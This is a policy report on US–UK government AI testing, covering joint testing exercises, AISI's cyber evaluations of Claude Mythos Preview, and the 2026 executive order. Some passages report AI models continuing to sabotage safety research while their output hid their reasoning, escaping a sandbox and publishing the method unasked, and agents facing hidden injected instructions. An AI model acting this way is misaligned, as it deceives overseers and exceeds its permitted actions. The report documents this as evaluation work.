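The United States used that condition within three months. Officials confirmed on 15 December that they had suspended the technology deal, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The disputes had little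 to do with testing AI. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* mentions American complaints about trade in cars, medicines and steel, and suggests the suspension may have been meant to pressure London. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, adds farm products, online safety rules and Britain's tax on large digital companies to the list.

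Work on parts of the deal restarted in February 2026. *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cited a *Financial Times* report that officials were discussing nuclear power and fusion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not moving forward. At the end of October 2026, Kirkwood called the revival partial and the deal's future uncertain.

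Both institutes continued testing models after the suspension. Each gets models through its own arrangements with developers, which do not depend on the technology deal. In April 2026, four months after the suspension, OpenAI listed separate evaluations of hacking ability by CAISI and AISI in its safety document for a new model, GPT-5.5. Both governments still had access to OpenAI's models, but the separate evaluations are not evidence that the institutes were still sharing their results.

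## The joint exercises of the international network of institutes

AISI and CAISI also work together in the International Network, and CAISI was still taking part in February 2026, two months after Washington suspended the technology deal. But the Network includes eight other bodies, and its published work is about how to test AI models. As far as the public record shows, its three joint exercises used only models already available to the public.

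### From San Francisco to Seoul

Raimondo launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members first met in San Francisco that November. They were government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union's AI Office. The same ten were still members in July 2026.

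The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting, and CAISI became the Network's first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members chose four areas for joint work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting tests, and "global inclusion and information sharing". On the day the Network began, the US government also announced a separate domestic taskforce for its most sensitive testing, which would bring together CAISI, the National Security Agency, and the Defense and Energy Departments, among others, to test models for dangers to national security.

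The Network met again in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver that July. In December 2025 CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year. Britain also became Network Coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, and mentions no power over the other members. At its next major meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, the Network produced its first document on best practice.

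### Three exercises

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in the Network's three published exercises. They found no later exercises as of October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, one of them closed |
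| Already public? | Yes | Yes | Three yes, the closed one probably |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, languages | Safeguards, hacking | Fraud and data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| American role | Joint lead, ran tests | Comments on the hacking analysis | None recorded |

The main result of the first exercise, a pilot, was that three competent teams could get different scores from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean staff tested Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that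 they had set different limits on how much the model could write and that their software picked out its final answers in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage of text, some of which cannot be answered from the passage, to see whether the model invents an answer. On a measure that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 when CAISI tested it, 77.5 when the Singaporeans did and 73.3 when AISI did. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but CAISI had spent longer improving its prompts and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had given it basic instructions. The gap of more than nine points between the CAISI and AISI results was larger than most of the gaps between different models that the two institutes reported in their own joint tests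 that autumn.

CAISI alone ran the third test, which covered 14 languages, and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The members acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model, but used them to practise testing together.

### Safeguards in ten languages

For the February 2025 exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all of them on two models with downloadable weights, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*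 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Of the five categories, protection against jailbreaks was the weakest and protection of intellectual property was the strongest. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automatic judge might easily rate such an answer as safe. According to Adan and colleagues, the judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones.

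Vij and colleagues relied on a single run for each language and, for most languages, only a few reviewers. Some of the translations were also too literal. The exercise therefore gave better evidence about the difficulties of testing in many languages than about the safety of either model.

Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. AISI ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges that CAISI had used in 2024, and on an internal set of 13,000 prompts that France supplied. Japan and South Korea translated material to test whether the language of the instructions affected the model's abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for the hacking tests and warns against using the exercise to judge whether a model is fit for release. It reports that the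 exercise took less time than the pilot because the testers used one testing program, AISI's Inspect, and agreed on prompts at the start.

### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The Network published its third exercise at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests in which the agent came across a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, such as by posting a file containing a password.

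*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average across the languages and the other about 23%. These are poor results, but a failure did not necessarily mean that the agent had done something dangerous. An agent could also fail by refusing an ordinary request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks. Two other models acted as judges. They disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

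The agents sometimes seemed to realise that the tools were fake. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then remarked that the exercise involved a fictional character. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools.

Britain led the hacking part, in which AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models with downloadable weights on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. The choice of test mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and letting the models write more did not help either. One model used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate because the model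 was mostly repeating unproductive approaches. A larger allowance may help stronger models more.

Seah and colleagues did not name the models. The better agent in the fraud tests was probably a commercial product already on sale. The researchers cite its developer's own statements about the languages it supported, and they chose the models for variety in size and openness. The developer kept the model's weights private, so it could in principle have been an unreleased model.

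### Where the Americans were

The Australian government's lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States. For the second, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members. Vij and colleagues list the same nine, but their report covers only the language tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary of the whole exercise credits the US with "input and analysis" on hacking, so the Australian list is incomplete. The American contribution still seems to have been small. Adan and colleagues found no record of CAISI running a model or designing a test for this exercise.

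*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, correctly omits the United States from its list of participants in the third exercise. Seah and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* both list nine participants without the US, and Adan and colleagues conclude that it did not take part. The only contrary evidence is Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, a short notice that mentions ten countries. The notice covers both exercises together, and its figure probably refers loosely to the Network's membership.

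The United States jointly led the first exercise in November 2024, contributed only comments to the second in February 2025, and took no part in the third in July. The change of administration in January may be the cause, but none of the reports gives a reason. CAISI remained active in both testing and the Network. It was examining the security of ChatGPT Agent in July and hosted the other members in December. The third exercise also used CAISI's version of Cybench, which the centre had published online.

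CAISI lost little information about American models by staying away from the exercises, because none of the models tested was known to be unreleased. But it missed the working discussions in which the other institutes learned how to test agents across languages, and could read only what they published.

### Agreeing on how to test

The members had agreed in San Francisco that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. These criteria are hard to disagree with and leave most practical questions open. In February 2026 the Network published a more specific list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations, based on the San Diego discussions.

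The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the fuller guidance that the members completed for the Seoul meeting. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, and make results comparable through the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score it. It also covers elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), keeping logs, and finding faults. Much of the guidance deals with problems the members met in the pilot, when different limits and prompts produced different scores.

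Individual members published papers on questions the guidance left open. Singapore wrote about testing a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it. France advised evaluators with limited time or access to begin by asking what decision their results would inform, and which results would change it. Canada argued that testers should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as hacking datasets or new jailbreaks.

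In 2024 the US government wanted this work to help avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", which would burden American companies selling abroad. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also intends to keep advocating for American interests. Neither statement mentions learning from foreign institutes about American companies' unreleased models.

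By that standard, the Network has probably served Washington well. NIST claims that the February consensus reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST has an interest in making that claim, but the UK AI Security Institute also describes the Seoul guidance as a complement to a NIST document. Although American officials missed the third exercise, they have helped write the methods that other governments may use to test American products.

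### What the Network can tell Washington

Shared methods would help CAISI interpret a British finding about an unreleased model. After the pilot, its staff know to ask how long AISI let the model write, how hard the testers worked on their prompts and how they scored the answers. Without those details, CAISI could mistake a difference in method for a difference in ability.

No public evidence shows that any member has passed on confidential results about a model through the Network. Members have shared other unpublished material. In the pilot, the three leading institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers, but the model was public. France also let AISI run an internal French hacking benchmark. "Information sharing" is one of the Network's stated purposes, though its published aims do not specify whether this includes confidential information about particular models. Officials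 may also have talked privately at the meetings.

The Network would be poorly suited to sharing such secrets. A developer that agrees to show its test results to two governments may well object to showing them to ten, and AISI and CAISI could already share information under their own memorandum. They kept their joint work separate from the Network's in the autumn of 2024, when they tested unreleased models with each other and Llama with the Network. The Network's exercises also used finished models, so they gave the US government no information about how an American company had trained one.

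## The British evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

While the Network compared methods on public models, AISI continued to test unreleased American ones. In April 2026 it published detailed measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, which had just alarmed Washington. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but decided against a general release, largely because it could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. The company instead offered it to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

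### An attack in 32 steps

AISI's main test was The Last Ones, a "cyber range" that simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

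A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than a single hacking challenge. If each step had an independent 96% chance of success, a model would finish all 32 steps only about 27% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can retry one that fails, but small weaknesses at individual steps still lower its chance of finishing the chain.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that gap comes from the three complete runs, since the averages imply that Mythos Preview got through only about 18 steps in its seven failed attempts. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. In late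 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had solved almost nothing above apprentice level.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's office IT systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The ranges were also easier than many real targets because they had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

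AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's earlier study of seven models on the two ranges, found that performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, such as from 1 million tokens to 10 million or from 10 million to 100 million. An attacker who could pay for more tokens than AISI allowed would probably have done better than 3 in 10.

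### How fast the abilities were growing

By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had thus matched the first Mythos checkpoint on the test that made Mythos well known. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who pointed to similar scores on other hacking tests and to the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. The similar scores are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but the absence of a catastrophe within a few weeks is much weaker evidence.

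AISI estimated the speed of progress using a different set of narrower tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. From each model's results, it worked out a "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that the model would complete with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

AISI fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold each year. A government planning on the November estimate would have expected the horizon after a year to be only about half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether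 they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. It was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. The figures for the newest models are much less certain. AISI had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell where it would begin to fail. AISI had also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which understated what all the models could do.

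### What American agencies tested

American agencies had their own access to Mythos Preview, despite the government's dispute with Anthropic. Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that talks between the company and the Pentagon had broken down earlier in the year over the use of its models in classified settings, and that the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump had also banned federal agencies from working with the company. On 14 April Politico reported that agencies were quietly getting round the ban and that CAISI was testing the model's hacking abilities. Reuters relayed the report in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not immediately confirm it.

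If Politico was right, CAISI was testing the model within a week of the announcement. Whether CAISI had started earlier, as AISI had, is not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that outside testers included "government organizations" but does not name them.

Other agencies had uneven access. On 21 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model, although other agencies were using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. CISA later used it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to anonymous sources cited in CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*.

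The most dramatic American finding came from the intelligence agencies. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a more modest account from an unnamed official, who confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run such tests and that the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

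These tests used real government systems, so Washington may have learned things from them that AISI could not have learned from a simulated network without defenders. But the public has only two brief, conflicting descriptions of the tests, and neither gives success rates or explains the method. CAISI does not appear to have published any results for Mythos Preview. AISI's reports are therefore the most detailed government measurements of the model available to outsiders, and perhaps to American officials without access to the classified work.

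### Whether Washington used the British results

AISI published its first results in April. In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and on 2 June Trump signed his order on voluntary federal review. Accounts from the time point to Anthropic itself, rather than the British findings, as the source of the alarm behind these American moves.

Anthropic briefed US officials before it launched the model. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that this led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell to call in the heads of the largest American banks. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), the White House began working faster on AI policy after Anthropic's announcement. In Congress, staff on at least three committees had held briefings with the company or requested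 them by mid-April. When Warner raised the matter in June, he cited an American general.

Washington clearly had its own sources, but that does not rule out a British contribution. American officials could read AISI's published reports, and AISI could have shared its findings confidentially under the 2024 memorandum.

Some administration officials had reason to want a second opinion on Anthropic's claims. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that one official said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in its warnings about hacking. AISI had nothing to gain from sales of Mythos Preview. Its results supported the claim that the model was a real advance, but also showed that GPT-5.5 was not far behind. It is not known whether the official read AISI's results.

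British findings may also have reached Washington through Anthropic's System Card, which summarised hacking tests by unnamed outside partners on an "early snapshot" of the model. The results closely resemble AISI's. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it failed a test range built around industrial equipment. Anthropic said the corporate attack would take a human "over 10 hours", rather than AISI's 20, and left out how many attempts had succeeded. It also reported, as AISI's April account did not, that the model could escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, by using known flaws or setup mistakes, but found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. If AISI was the tester, American officials could read its main conclusions on launch day, in a form that Anthropic had edited.

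The first documented American use of The Last Ones came in July, when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had also completed it, so the test was already becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models.

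This joint test is also good evidence that UK AISI and CAISI were still working together seven months after Washington suspended the technology deal. They compared Kimi K3 with American models whose system-level safeguards had been disabled. They did not say which institute had run each test, and they did not single out Mythos Preview in the results for The Last Ones. CAISI was using a British test by July, but it is unclear whether it used the British results for Mythos Preview in the spring.

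### What two checkpoints show

In the joint tests of 2024, the institutes described one pre-release version of each model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and found that the model's abilities had changed under the same name. It concluded that a later version of an existing model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do, even without a new release. An agency that tests a model only once, before launch, may soon be relying on an outdated result.

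The increase from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts between them. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the newer checkpoint completed that range and the older one had failed to.

Anthropic's System Card also compares the behaviour of two unreleased checkpoints. Outside testers, again unnamed, gave each checkpoint a piece of AI safety research in which earlier steps had begun to sabotage the work, and watched whether it would continue the sabotage. The earlier checkpoint did so in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The testers could also read the models' reasoning. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its reasoning, which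 suggested that it was hiding what it was doing. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 5%.

Both comparisons show the effects of development but not their cause. AISI did not report how far apart its two checkpoints were in training, how much computing Anthropic had used between them, or what data and rewards had shaped the newer one. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had been trying to improve the model's hacking. Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the training at several points because early versions had behaved recklessly. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. AISI received its first checkpoint during this period,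 but the date is not public.

Anthropic partly explained the larger jump from its earlier models to Mythos Preview. On its internal index of general ability, its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the change. After interviewing the staff involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to advances that human researchers made with little help from AI. It kept the details private because they were sensitive. Anthropic told some outside reviewers more, but the only ones it named as having been told were METR and Epoch AI, neither of which is a government body.

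## American government testing under the June 2026 executive order

While AISI was measuring Mythos Preview, the US government was expanding its own testing programme. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, and four weeks later Trump's order assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. On paper, the US government can now examine most of the leading American models before their release. The quality of its testing is harder to judge, because CAISI has little money, lost two directors within four months, and has stopped publishing its research.

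### Five developers under agreement

The three new partners were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their agreements, announced on 5 May in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release and do research with them. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new versions reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not explain what had changed. Meta, another large American developer, is not among the five companies.

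CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since it signed its first agreements in August 2024. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST did not list the models or say how many tests took place before release. The total also does not show how thorough the evaluations were, since a quick check of a minor update and a long attack on a company's safeguards could each count as one.

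The quality of access seems to have improved since 2024. The joint reports that year mentioned only one model with reduced safeguards, which CAISI used for grading answers. NIST says developers now "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

CAISI can also draw on other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security testing group that the US government announced alongside the International Network in 2024. Taskforce members regularly comment on CAISI's work, and evaluators from across the government may join the tests. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff could use secret knowledge of weapons or of real hacking operations. In 2024, CAISI left knowledge of biological weapons out of its published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is not public whether classified tests have since covered it.

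### How the June 2026 order works

In May, NIST called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Within a month, Trump created a second route for this testing and put other agencies in charge of it.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Trump called it off because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

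The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA 60 days to design the system. For a developer that decides to take part, it should work as follows:

1. The developer approaches the government about a model that is still under development.
2. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The NSA's director decides whether they are advanced enough to make it a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
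3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
5. The developer releases the model. The order does not authorise officials to require a licence, permit or clearance first.

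The order mentions access only for models that the NSA has already classed as covered, but officials cannot run benchmarks for the initial assessment without access. Developers would have to either hand over the model at that stage too or run some of the tests themselves and report the scores. The order leaves this choice to the framework.

Thirty days is the maximum, and a company could offer three. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may have it for more than a month before the public does. Even a full 30-day review of Mythos Preview, ending with its announcement on 7 April, would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. By comparison, AISI spent about three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025.

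The order is much narrower than CAISI's agreements because it covers a model only if its hacking abilities qualify. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The NSA may, however, be the best judge of hacking ability in either country, because it employs state hackers, and AISI said in 2024 that it had no challenges at that level.

CAISI has a small formal role and no authority under Trump's order, which does not name it. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and is not among those the NSA's director should consult before classing a model as covered. CAISI may still do much of the technical work, since the order lets other agencies contribute.

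Companies have reasons to cooperate even though the order threatens no penalty. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans and to consider which staff will need security clearances. But they think the government's role is more institutionalised in AISI's testing, which is also voluntary, than in the American framework.

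### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to discuss it with companies the following Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

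OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework, according to an Axios report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. In the same report, an official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models will receive them. tportal lists American allies among those following the framework closely, but it is not publicly known whether British officials have seen it.

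In September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework or said when it would. It does not appear to have published it since. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. One of the few known submissions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is known only because Sam Altman mentioned it to Axios.

The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tasks secret, because published tasks could end up in training data. Without revealing any tasks, the government could still say whether it receives models with reduced safeguards, how long a typical review lasts and what happens when reviewers find something alarming. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

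### Money, staff and directors

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and the ratio reported by the Associated Press (AP) implies roughly $80 million for AISI. CAISI now has agreements with five of the world's largest AI developers, and its budget has to cover testing their models, its work on Chinese models and its share of drafting standards. AP calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that staff have left, but gives no staff numbers for either institute. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in 2024.

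This comparison understates what the US government as a whole can spend. The NSA and the other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce have their own staff and budgets, and the NSA's spending on AI tests is not public. The comparison is fair for the work that only CAISI does, such as testing a commercial product's security or publishing results that companies and other governments can use.

Some members of Congress want CAISI to have more funding. In April 2026, a group in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) argued for funding NIST and CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its request does not necessarily mean that it wants strict testing, but it suggests that OpenAI finds the current CAISI too small to be useful.

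CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him four days later, a reversal covered in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic for the removal. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after about three months. His departure was confirmed on 20 July, less than two weeks before the framework was due, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The director of NIST has since also run CAISI in an acting capacity.

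Technical staff can keep running tests when CAISI's director changes. But the change probably weakens CAISI's position with companies that negotiate each agreement individually, and in arguments with larger agencies about who should get a model first.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, one of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The *Journal* also described Trump's order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Bessent. These reports suggest that control over AI testing was moving from the Commerce Department to officials concerned with security and finance.

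Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent the first known congressional letter about the halt on 30 June, although AP dates Congress's questions to August. Writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible and argued that the research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

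Senate Democrats followed in August. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) describes a letter in which a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assesses frontier models and when it limits access to them. The letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, which is a sign of how scattered responsibility had become.

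Ten days later, Khanna made the more specific complaint that CAISI had stopped including findings about propaganda and censorship in its latest work on Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). CAISI was still publishing, however, and in July it released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) tested the model's abilities, security and safeguards and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models.

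The halt therefore seems to have been selective at first, sparing at least some work on Chinese models. By November, AP was reporting without qualification that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Readers interested in unreleased American models lost less than this suggests, because CAISI had published few results about those models even before June.

AP also reported in November that CAISI officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who asked not to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a tester can gain the president's attention and lose the freedom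 to give him unwelcome findings. Outsiders would notice such a change more easily if CAISI still published its results.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI and AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, about six weeks after the reports of the halt. Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The institutes warned the public while Moonshot still controlled the only copies, but they had not tested the model before its release.

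UK AISI and CAISI ran The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that AISI had used on Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Early stages include crashing the program, and the last is gaining the ability to run any code on the victim's machine.

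Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A model that can crash a browser but not take it over is much more useful to an expert, who might finish the attack, than to a novice.

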